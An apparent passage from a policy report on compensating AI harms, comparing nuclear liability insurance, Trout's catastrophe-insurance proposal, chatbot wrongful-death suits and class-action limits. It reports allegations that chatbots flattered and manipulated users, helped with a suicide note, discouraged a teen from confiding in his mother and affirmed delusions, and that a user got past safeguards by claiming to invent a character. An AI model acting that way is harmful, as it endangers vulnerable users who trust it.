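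| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Any further damage | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the remaining $9.5 billion equally across the 95 reactors, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, so they owe $100 million per reactor. A company with one reactor owes that amount whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's.

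The owners can pay in yearly instalments, which in 2021 were limited to about $20.5 million per reactor. At that rate, the $100 million would take about five years to collect. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that companies could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. A federal court must approve a plan for who gets priority before payments can exceed 15 percent of the money.

The layers together total a little over $16 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $200 billion of damage. After an accident of that size in the United States, victims would depend on Congress for more than 90% of their compensation. Congress has promised to review such a disaster and take whatever action it finds necessary, but has not promised a specific amount.

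### One payer and fewer defences

Many companies help to design, build and maintain a reactor, and a neighbour whose land is contaminated can't easily find out which one was at fault. The law therefore *channels* the duty to pay to the operator. A supplier may still be legally at fault, but the operator's insurance also covers the supplier, so victims can bring all their claims to the operator. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same insurance covered the plant's owners, designers, maintenance firms and equipment makers.

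Channelling makes the operator liable to victims, so they don't have to argue over which company failed. Because a supplier pays victims nothing for a bad part, the operator has to check the quality of what it buys. Such checks are easier for a power company with engineers on site than they would be for an AI developer whose model thousands of other firms have adapted.

Investors don't always trust the arrangement. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times report reposted by nuclear-news, describes how Japanese lenders to reactors planned in Tennessee and Alabama feared they might have to pay for a meltdown. American officials assured them they would not, but had put nothing in writing.

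Under the 1957 law, many states still required victims to prove negligence, so in 1966 Congress added a *waiver of defences* for serious accidents. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator can no longer argue that it was careful. A claimant then has to show only an injury or damaged property, the amount of the loss, and a causal link to the radioactive material released.

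Victims can also sue up to three years after they learned, or should have learned, of their injury and its cause, however long ago the accident was. This rule would suit AI injuries better than the emergency vaccine fund's one-year limit.

Even with the waiver, a sick neighbour still has to prove specific causation. This is the hardest question, because cancer caused by radiation usually looks the same as any other cancer. A British scheme for nuclear workers instead pays according to the probability that radiation caused the disease. The waiver also applies only if the NRC declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and in 1980 it decided that even Three Mile Island was not one.

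### What the insurers have paid

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a group of insurance companies, writes all the liability policies. From 1957 to 2018 it received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million, including legal and other expenses. Three Mile Island, the country's worst reactor accident, accounts for about $71 million of this.

Much of the money insurers paid after the Three Mile Island accident covered losses that were easy to verify. When Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were ready to advance them money for living expenses. They asked families to return whatever they didn't spend, and received several thousand dollars. The insurers also replaced the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

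Claims over illness were much less successful. About 2,000 people sued, but the federal courts rejected the test cases because the claimants could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the accident had no detectable effects on health, so the courts were probably right. The litigation still lasted until 2003, 24 years after the accident.

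Of the $71 million, $42 million went to victims and $29 million went to expenses, or 69 cents for each dollar of compensation. In the routine vaccine fund, petitioners' lawyers alone cost 45 cents per dollar of compensation. The whole process was evidently expensive even though evacuees were paid quickly.

Insurers had $140 million available for Three Mile Island, so claims from the accident never reached the second layer, and no reactor owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. Nobody knows how quickly the money would arrive, or whether owners would go to court to avoid paying for a competitor's mistake. The $15 billion is money the industry has promised to pay after an accident, when it would be in serious trouble itself.

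### Whether operators police one another

Supporters of the system argue that shared premiums give every operator a reason to care how safe the others are. The size of this incentive depends on how likely an accident is. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance every year of causing $10 billion of damage. The owner of one reactor would expect to pay $10,000 a year for the risk at any other reactor, which would barely cover an inspector's visit. For all 94 other reactors together, it would expect to pay $940,000 a year, so inspections are worth paying for if the owners organise them jointly.

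Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. INPO passed the warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

The timing suggests that shared retrospective premiums were not the main reason reactor owners founded INPO. Owners had been liable for these premiums since 1975, but they founded INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. That accident cost the other owners nothing in premiums, but it frightened the public and brought stricter regulation, which hurt the whole industry.

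INPO's power over its members also comes more from another kind of insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover at each site for cleaning up the plant itself, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, and it requires them to belong to INPO, so an operator that left INPO would have nowhere to buy the cover.

ANI inspects plants itself and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that ANI's ratings tend to agree with those of the NRC and INPO. That is good evidence that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but it doesn't show that surcharges improve how plants are run. The liability premium for a site with one reactor averages $1.1 million a year, roughly one day's electricity revenue for a large reactor.

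The risk of losing their own plant in a meltdown gives operators a much stronger reason to be careful. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. AI developers lack this incentive when a chatbot gives bad advice, because the chatbot still works afterward.

Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that critical safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. They may deserve some, but the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience in the same decades. Economists can't measure the insurers' effect by comparing states, as they did for workers' compensation, because every large American reactor has been under the same law.

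### How much the cap is worth

The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics regard the limit on liability as an unjustified subsidy. Supporters such as the American Nuclear Society reply that the law has cost taxpayers very little. Both can be right, because the government doesn't pay the operators directly, but the operators don't pay for the risk of damage above the cap. People who live nearby bear that risk, as do taxpayers if Congress funds compensation.

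Economists disagree widely about the value of this protection. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell inferred the price of full insurance from what insurers charged for limited cover. They put the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about $22 million under the higher limits that Congress set in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the later figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor.

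Such a wide range is unsurprising, because the answer depends on the probability of an accident that has hardly ever happened. A $200 billion accident would exceed the current cap by about $184 billion. If each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of such an accident, the expected uninsured loss is $18.4 million per reactor a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is $184,000. Engineers and insurers have given probabilities for real reactors that differ by nearly this factor of 100.

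These calculations also tend to overstate the subsidy from the cap itself. Without the cap, bankruptcy would still leave most of the losses from a $200 billion accident unpaid, and the shared premiums at least add money from other companies. But suppliers and power companies have repeatedly told Congress that without a limit they would probably leave the industry. They had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but if they meant it, the limit is worth more to them than the lowest estimates imply.

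The operator's own share of the harm matters more for safety than the size of the subsidy. Within the second layer, the owner of one reactor pays about one cent of each extra dollar of damage, whether the accident happens at its reactor or someone else's. Above the cap, it pays nothing. The liability rules alone would therefore produce very careless operators. The main safeguards against this are licensing, inspection and the value of the plant.

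### Trout's proposal for frontier AI

Trout's 2024 plan for compulsory catastrophe insurance takes the nuclear system as its model. It covers catastrophes and near misses, which he calls "Critical AI Occurrences". Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of biological or other weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Liability would be strict and would fall exclusively on the developer, so victims could not claim from any other company. A cap on liability would let insurers offer affordable cover. The developer could still object that a victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the loss.

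By 2025 Trout had a more detailed proposal, which would require only a few developers to buy insurance, for named catastrophic risks, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, as large technology companies often do, because a subsidiary would not be an independent check on them.

Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured and would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. By comparison, the average premium for a single-reactor site is about 0.2 percent of its $500 million cover. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to set up a joint company like ANI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial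 Intelligence Technologies* also use Price-Anderson as a model for federal support.

The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge a risk from almost no past losses. Trout's best evidence is a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A study of actual incidents published in 1992 produced a rate closer to the insurers' estimate.

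This is encouraging, but it is one case, and the insurers may have been right partly by accident. As Trout notes elsewhere, insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. Anyone who infers a probability from a high premium will mistake some of that extra charge for a higher estimate of the risk. Trout points out that AI systems are easier to test than reactors, since an insurer can attack a live model cheaply. But models change much faster, so test results will soon be out of date.

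Trout, who now works for a company that helps insurers price AI risk, acknowledges that insurers may fail to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. He thinks premiums that rise with the scale of deployment would still help, because developers would release risky systems less widely, even if they did not build them more carefully.

The amount of cover is another weakness. An insurer with $2 billion at stake, like a developer facing bankruptcy, gains nothing from precautions that only make the largest disasters smaller. And $2 billion is a small amount for the richest developers.

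### Losses without an accident

Trout writes that regulation by insurance "always struggles with diffuse harms", and he doesn't offer his plan as a remedy for them. He also argues against making the compulsory cover broad, because insurers would then spend their effort on a mass of routine claims and do less to prevent catastrophes.

The wrong tax answers described earlier show how badly a nuclear-style pool would fit this kind of harm. They cost 500,000 people a total of $50 million a year. If each wrong answer counts as an incident, the average incident costs $100. If each version of the model counts as one incident, and the developer replaces it after six months, the incident costs $25 million. Both amounts are far below a $500 million threshold, even if every victim claims.

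The total cost of serious injuries could also stay below the threshold. At the rate in the earlier example, ten million heavy chatbot users would have 300 extra breakdowns a year. At $1 million each, these would cost $300 million a year, and the other developers would still owe nothing.

Even with a lower threshold, claimants would still have to prove that an AI model caused their harm. After Three Mile Island, adjusters needed to know little more than where a family lived and when it had left home, because the evacuation had caused the expense. A claim for a tax penalty might be almost as easy to check, but a user who blames a chatbot for a mental breakdown would have much the same difficulty proving the cause as the neighbours who blamed radiation for their illnesses and lost their cases.

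Officials would also have to decide when the scheme applied. Tran classes nuclear accidents as low-complexity risks, even though their effects last for years, and compares the slow spread of AI errors and biases to environmental damage. A reactor accident has a date and a place, and instruments record the release, but there is no comparable record of when a chatbot's advice became harmful.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI. It also answers a related objection from critics of comparisons with nuclear weapons, who had said that AI lacks the weapons' "discrete catastrophic events". The paper replies that it is comparing AI with civilian power stations. This avoids the analogy with an arms race, but a meltdown is also a discrete event, so the objection still holds for harm that builds up gradually.

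The nuclear policies cover some gradual harm, including harm from the routine discharge of radioactive material. A first layer of AI insurance could also cover gradual harm for people able to prove their claims. But the pooled layer, with its billions of dollars and shared interest in safety, would remain unavailable.

Inspection is the part of the nuclear insurance system that would transfer best to AI. ANI can't rate a reactor by its record of meltdowns, so it sends engineers to inspect the plant. An insurer could similarly ask a model ten thousand tax questions and count the wrong answers, without waiting for anyone to notice a loss. However accurate the tests are, a liability insurer's premium will leave out losses that nobody claims for. A fund that charges developers for estimated losses could make better use of the same tests.

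## Lawsuits over serious injuries attributed to chatbots

No fund pays people injured by AI models, so they have to sue the developer or settle with it. In 2024, American families began suing over deaths they blame on chatbots. Their cases are the best available evidence of what an individual claim can achieve when the harm is serious and its cause is uncertain.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

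Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, that October. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025), she alleged that the company had programmed its chatbots to pass themselves off as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. She also sued Google, which had licensed the technology, claiming that it was a co-creator.

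Garcia argued that the app was defective and that the company had been careless in offering it to children. Character Technologies replied that the law did not allow such a claim. Its main argument, reproduced in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), was that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech bars claims for injury caused by harmful speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes a related argument, that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.

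In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida let most of the claims continue. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the claimant's account of the facts is true and decides only whether it would support a claim. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as failing to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

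Her ruling is the most important so far on the speech defence, but it settles very little. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, an analysis from the Washington think tank AEI, points out that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims will fail, including those for negligence. Claimants would then have to show that the output incited violence, a test that very few could meet.

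In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google announced a settlement on undisclosed terms, so no appeal court will review Conway's reasoning. In a settlement the developer pays one family, but the next family has to argue the same legal questions from the beginning. Developers can also choose which cases to settle. If they pay the families with the strongest evidence and fight the others, the weaker cases will produce the precedents.

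### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The Raines argue that OpenAI had a duty to protect vulnerable users and broke it by rushing out GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that the company removed a safeguard that had ended conversations about suicide, told the model to assume that users meant well, and gave it a flattering, humanlike manner that made users depend on it. They also bring a strict liability claim. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer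 would expect.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, helped him with a suicide note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. It also told him many times to seek help. OpenAI's monitoring software scored his messages for signs of self-harm and flagged them repeatedly, but the Raines allege that nobody acted on the flags.

Those flags are unusually good evidence of carelessness. Under the Hand formula, they show that the probability of harm was high for this user and that the company's own system had detected it. But the precaution also imposes a burden. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats. If it cut them all off or called their families, some would lose conversations they find helpful, and others would be exposed to relatives they have reason to fear.

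OpenAI denies responsibility and relies on the same logs. It gives five reasons:

- ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.
- He had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it.
- He got information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website.
- He avoided the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was inventing a character.
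- He broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The second and third reasons concern specific causation. California law requires the defendant's conduct to have been a substantial factor in the harm, but not the only cause, so an earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself. But OpenAI should win if it can persuade a jury that Adam would have died anyway. Many courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example where the defendant's conduct caused the mental illness that led to the suicide.

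The argument from the terms of use seems weaker, because a company that forbids people to discuss suicide with its product evidently expects that some of them will, and manufacturers usually have to guard against foreseeable misuse. The more than 100 referrals are harder for the Raines to answer. A jury could take them as proof of reasonable care, or as proof that the company's software detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

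A user's earlier mental health affects how hard it is to prove that a chatbot caused the harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions. Habib's family can more easily rule out other explanations. The man with bipolar disorder has to separate the harm ChatGPT caused from what his illness would have caused anyway, and he may recover damages only for the harm ChatGPT caused.

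### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On 6 November 2025, two groups of lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned the suicides of people aged 17 to 48. The other three came from adults who say ChatGPT caused them to have delusions. In a press release quoted by MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

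Chat logs are again the central evidence. In the early hours of the day he died, Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it replied with an approving farewell. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that his parents trace his mental illness to the product's upgrade to GPT-4o. Such a claim can help with specific causation because experts can compare a user's conversations before and after the upgrade, though they still have to account for other changes in the user's life.

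The claimants in the seven suits asked the courts to bring their cases and the Raines' before one judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request in February and covered 12 cases from four counties. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, perhaps because theirs was the oldest case and the order paused every case until the courts assigned a permanent judge. The order set no trial date.

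Coordinating the cases mainly saves money on preparation, and they can still be tried separately. In their request to the Superior Court of California, the lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require questioning at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and retrieving terabytes of records.

These costs are also why only serious injuries lead to individual suits. A lawyer who works for a share of the award can afford experts only if a jury might award a large sum, such as millions for a death.

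The group's 33 cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. Focal News reported on 1 December 2026 that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI's lawyers call it a service, which would put it outside product liability law. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Appeal courts have so far given little guidance on such cases.

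This point may matter less than the amount of argument over it suggests. Even if OpenAI wins on it, the families can still claim for negligence, and courts already judge most complaints about a product's design by weighing risks against benefits, much as they do in negligence cases. Winning on free speech would help OpenAI far more because it could defeat both kinds of claim. A third possible defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. It applies poorly to chatbots because the company's own model writes the replies.

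The nearest comparison is with lawsuits against social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026, state court verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors. Those verdicts show that claimants can win when they blame a platform's design for psychological harm. But the verdicts came after years of preparation, and thousands of similar claims were still pending.

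### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some of the people who died had never used the chatbot involved. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

The deaths led to two suits. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in state court, where its case joined the coordinated group, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to put the federal case aside because it was so similar to the state one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one. The two courts may therefore hear much of the same evidence and reach different conclusions.

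A stranger also has more trouble showing that the developer owed them a duty. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

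That reply is less convincing where staff did know something. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, has also sued over a mass shooting in Canada. Its complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to tell the police about the shooter's account and only deactivated it, and that the shooter then opened another. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not alert the police, and Altman has apologised publicly.

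Cases like these could give developers a reason to monitor conversations less closely, much as negligence liability can discourage research into safer designs. Courts can reduce this problem by treating a failure to monitor as careless in itself, and strict liability or an experience-rated fund would avoid it.

A court can also protect a potential victim before an injury happens, which a compensation fund is not set up to do. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked and gave the company until 17 April to hand over his chat logs.

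### How the victim's share of blame reduces compensation

OpenAI's arguments about misuse matter even if the company loses on causation, because a jury can divide the blame. American states treat a partly responsible victim in three main ways. The table shows what the victim's side would receive for a loss of $1 million.

| Rule | Victim 10% at fault | Victim 49% at fault | Victim 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
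| Comparative negligence (California) | $900,000 | $510,000 | $400,000 |
| Comparative negligence with a 50 percent bar | $900,000 | $510,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence (a few states, such as Virginia) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Under a 50 percent bar, a victim with $1 million in damages gets $510,000 if they are 49 percent at fault, but nothing if they are 50 percent at fault. Some states, including Florida for most negligence claims, bar recovery only when the victim is more than 50 percent at fault.

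A second set of rules applies when several defendants share the blame. Suppose a jury sets damages for Adams's death at $10 million and finds her son 80 percent responsible and OpenAI 20 percent. Under *proportionate liability*, OpenAI pays $2 million, and her family can seek the other $8 million only from the son's estate, which may not have that much. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the whole $10 million from OpenAI. Many states mix the two, for example by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if it is more than half responsible.

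These rules affect the developer's incentives as well as the family's compensation. If juries typically assign 60 percent of the blame to the user, a developer pays at most 40 cents for each dollar of harm in California and nothing in a state with a 50 percent bar. A no-fault fund normally pays the same amount whether or not the victim was careless.

### An experiment with mock jurors

Jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which the law does not allow because an AI system is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) tested where that blame goes. The researchers recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short stories about accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

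Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that offered the system, the person who used it and the AI system. They then learned that the AI could not bear any fault and divided it again. In the last stage, they learned rules like those in the table and saw on screen how their percentages would change the payments.

About 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Participants blamed the AI much more often when the company had contributed to the harm. Nearly 40 percent of answers blamed the AI in the manuscript and data stories, compared with about 16 percent in the kidnapping story and 10 percent in the weight-loss plan story.

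Three participants who gave identical first answers about the manuscript show what could happen next.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | — |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | — |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | — |

Participant A moved all of the AI's blame to the company. Participant B spread it in proportion to the original shares, and participant C blamed the company less than before. Under comparative negligence, a victim with a $100,000 loss would be entitled to $90,000 under A's division of blame, $88,000 under B's and $75,000 under C's.

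In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent), participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the user. That count includes people like participant B, who only scaled up the remaining shares. If only larger shifts count, the figure is 27 percent, which is better evidence that people actively excuse the company. It may still be slightly too high, because every participant learned that the AI could not be at fault, so there was no comparison group to show how much people change their answers when simply asked twice.

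Knowing the payment rules made little difference. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who could recover, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that saw rules without thresholds. After adjusting for earlier answers, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the rules with thresholds raised the share of outcomes favourable to victims by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Victims therefore can't rely on sympathetic jurors to adjust their percentages so that the claim succeeds.

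The weight-loss story most resembles the chatbot suits. A man used an AI system to make a diet plan for a friend with kidney problems, and the friend ignored its advice to see a doctor. On average, participants put 64 percent of the blame on the friend, more than the researchers had intended. If a jury agreed, the friend would recover nothing in a state that bars claims by plaintiffs who are at least 50 percent at fault. A jury could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's point about its 100 referrals.

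The experiment is only a rough guide to the San Francisco cases. None of its stories involved a suicide or a mental health crisis, and the victim was never the person using the AI. In most of the real suits, the victim was the user, often a child, whom a jury may be reluctant to blame. Participants also read one-paragraph summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from experts and grieving parents and deliberate together.

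### What the companies changed

Developers have made several changes since the first suits, and each followed more than one kind of pressure.

| Change | Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI shows a crisis line to users who mention self-harm | October 2024 | Garcia sued the same month | Heavy press coverage of Sewell's death |
| OpenAI announces better crisis responses and parental controls | August 2025 | The Raines sued the same day | A detailed *New York Times* article, also the same day |
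| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | Garcia and other families were suing | A new California chatbot law and a bill in the US Senate |
| ChatGPT begins to estimate users' ages | January 2026 | Eight or more suits, two over boys under 18 | The California law had just taken effect |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | The coordinated cases focus on GPT-4o | Newer models had replaced it for almost all users |

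We can't tell from the dates alone which pressure worked. Bad publicity can lead a company to change a model without a lawsuit. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. Customers can also press a company to reverse a change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users protested that the company brought the model back within days.

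Regulation probably explains part of the change too. The California law requires chatbot operators to maintain a procedure for preventing suicidal content, so OpenAI and Character Technologies would have needed one even if nobody had sued. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 after press reports about the characters' conversations with children, not after a suit over a death.

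Yet the lawsuits helped create the other pressures. The Raines' complaint put Adam's conversations on the public record, and in September 2025 his parents and Garcia described their sons' deaths to Congress. A fund might weaken this effect. The manufacturer takes no part in a petition to the American vaccine fund, so the family has no opportunity to question its employees or obtain its internal messages. An AI fund would need another way to bring out such evidence, such as requiring developers to publish what they know about injuries.

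It is also unclear how much safer the changes made chatbots. Habib, 15, died about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls and two months after it withdrew GPT-4o. His family alleges that when he asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. If that account is accurate, the new safeguards did not protect him.

### Which injuries reach court

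A case usually reaches court only if the injury is severe, someone finds the conversations and a lawyer agrees to pay for the evidence. Habib's family nearly failed to find the conversations or a lawyer. Lebanese police examined his devices and left the family without information for three months, and his father only later found American lawyers. Other families may never learn that conversations existed, because the person deleted them or nobody has the password.

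A handful of law firms and advocacy groups brought most of the suits, and they have good reason to choose cases with sympathetic victims and shocking chat logs. The first eight cases all concerned GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. This model may have been unusually dangerous, but the lawyers may also have looked for cases they could prepare together.

The 33 coordinated cases don't measure how common these injuries are. The true number could be much higher, because most people with a valid claim may never bring it. In late 2025 the lawyers were investigating dozens more potential claims. But the number of suits could also exaggerate the harm. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so thousands of them would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of their families would find troubling conversations with it.

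The same uncertainty makes it hard to estimate how strongly the suits encourage developers to prevent harm. Suppose one in ten families with a valid claim sues, and those that sue recover half of their loss on average. The developer then pays for 5% of the harm, so a precaution saves it money only if it prevents more than $20 of harm for each dollar spent. Legal fees, punitive damages and bad publicity could make the incentive considerably stronger, and a ruling that the First Amendment protects chatbot output could remove most of it.

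## Small losses: class actions, settlement funds and suits by states

The families suing over deaths found lawyers because a jury might award them millions, but someone who lost $100 by following a chatbot's tax advice won't find one. With an even chance of winning, that claim is worth $50 on average. If an expert had to spend ten hours reviewing the conversation and the tax return at $400 an hour, the expert alone would cost $4,000, and American courts rarely make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs.

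Small claims courts are much cheaper. Those in California charge $30 for a claim of this size and don't let lawyers argue the case. But the claimant still gives up half a day and has to persuade a judge, without the help of an expert, that the chatbot caused the penalty.

A class action spreads the cost of suing, so 500,000 people who share a $5 million case pay $10 each. That works only if the court can answer the expensive questions once for everybody. If someone has to spend an hour checking each person's conversation, at $100 an hour, the checking costs as much as a $100 loss.

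### Similar claims and different conversations

A federal judge will usually allow a class action for damages only if the questions common to the group outweigh those that differ from person to person. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had made those decisions separately, so no single answer could explain why each woman had lost out.

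Chatbot conversations vary in much the same way. The 500,000 taxpayers could share evidence about how often the model was wrong, what the developer knew and what a check would have cost. But the judge would also need to know what each person asked, whether the answer was wrong, whether they followed it and whether they would have paid the penalty anyway. A developer's lawyers would argue that these individual questions outweigh the common ones, and the judge might well agree.

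Claims about data are easier to group because a company usually collects data from all its users in the same way. One example is the proposed class action over children's data that Bernard and Hendrix describe. A mother and her two children filed it in federal court in California.

Lawyers can also redefine the loss so that it is the same for everybody. Buyers of mislabelled food, for example, often claim the extra amount they paid because of the label, whether or not the food harmed them. Suppose a developer's false claims about accuracy let it charge ten million subscribers an extra $1 a month. Together they would overpay by $120 million a year, and nobody would have to find out which of them got a wrong answer.

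This theory leaves out people who use the free version, since they paid nothing. It also changes the developer's incentive, because the developer could avoid the claim by correcting its advertising and leaving its tax answers as they are.

### When an error has not yet hurt anyone

People who sue in federal court must also have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury. This requirement can exclude many people from a class, as it did in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021).

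TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold lenders an alert that flagged people whose names matched names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The company compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report carried the alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the same alert.

A federal law allowed damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of financial loss. The jury awarded each person $984.22, plus punitive damages of $6,353.08, for a total of about $60 million. An appeal court reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

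The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that most of the class had no standing to sue over the inaccurate alerts. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members to potential lenders. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but no lender had seen the alerts. The majority compared those files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer. At the appeal court's rate of about $4,900 each, the 1,853 would receive about $9 million in total.

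A taxpayer who paid a $100 penalty has a concrete injury. But people whose data a company leaked may not have one if no criminal has used the data, and a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may not have one if nobody else reads the conversation. The court accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an order to stop a practice, but that risk alone does not justify damages.

State courts don't have to follow this rule, and Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in his dissent that they might become the only place for such claims. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether a federal class may include some people without an injury. It took a case on that question in 2025 but dismissed it without giving an answer.

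### Terms that forbid class actions

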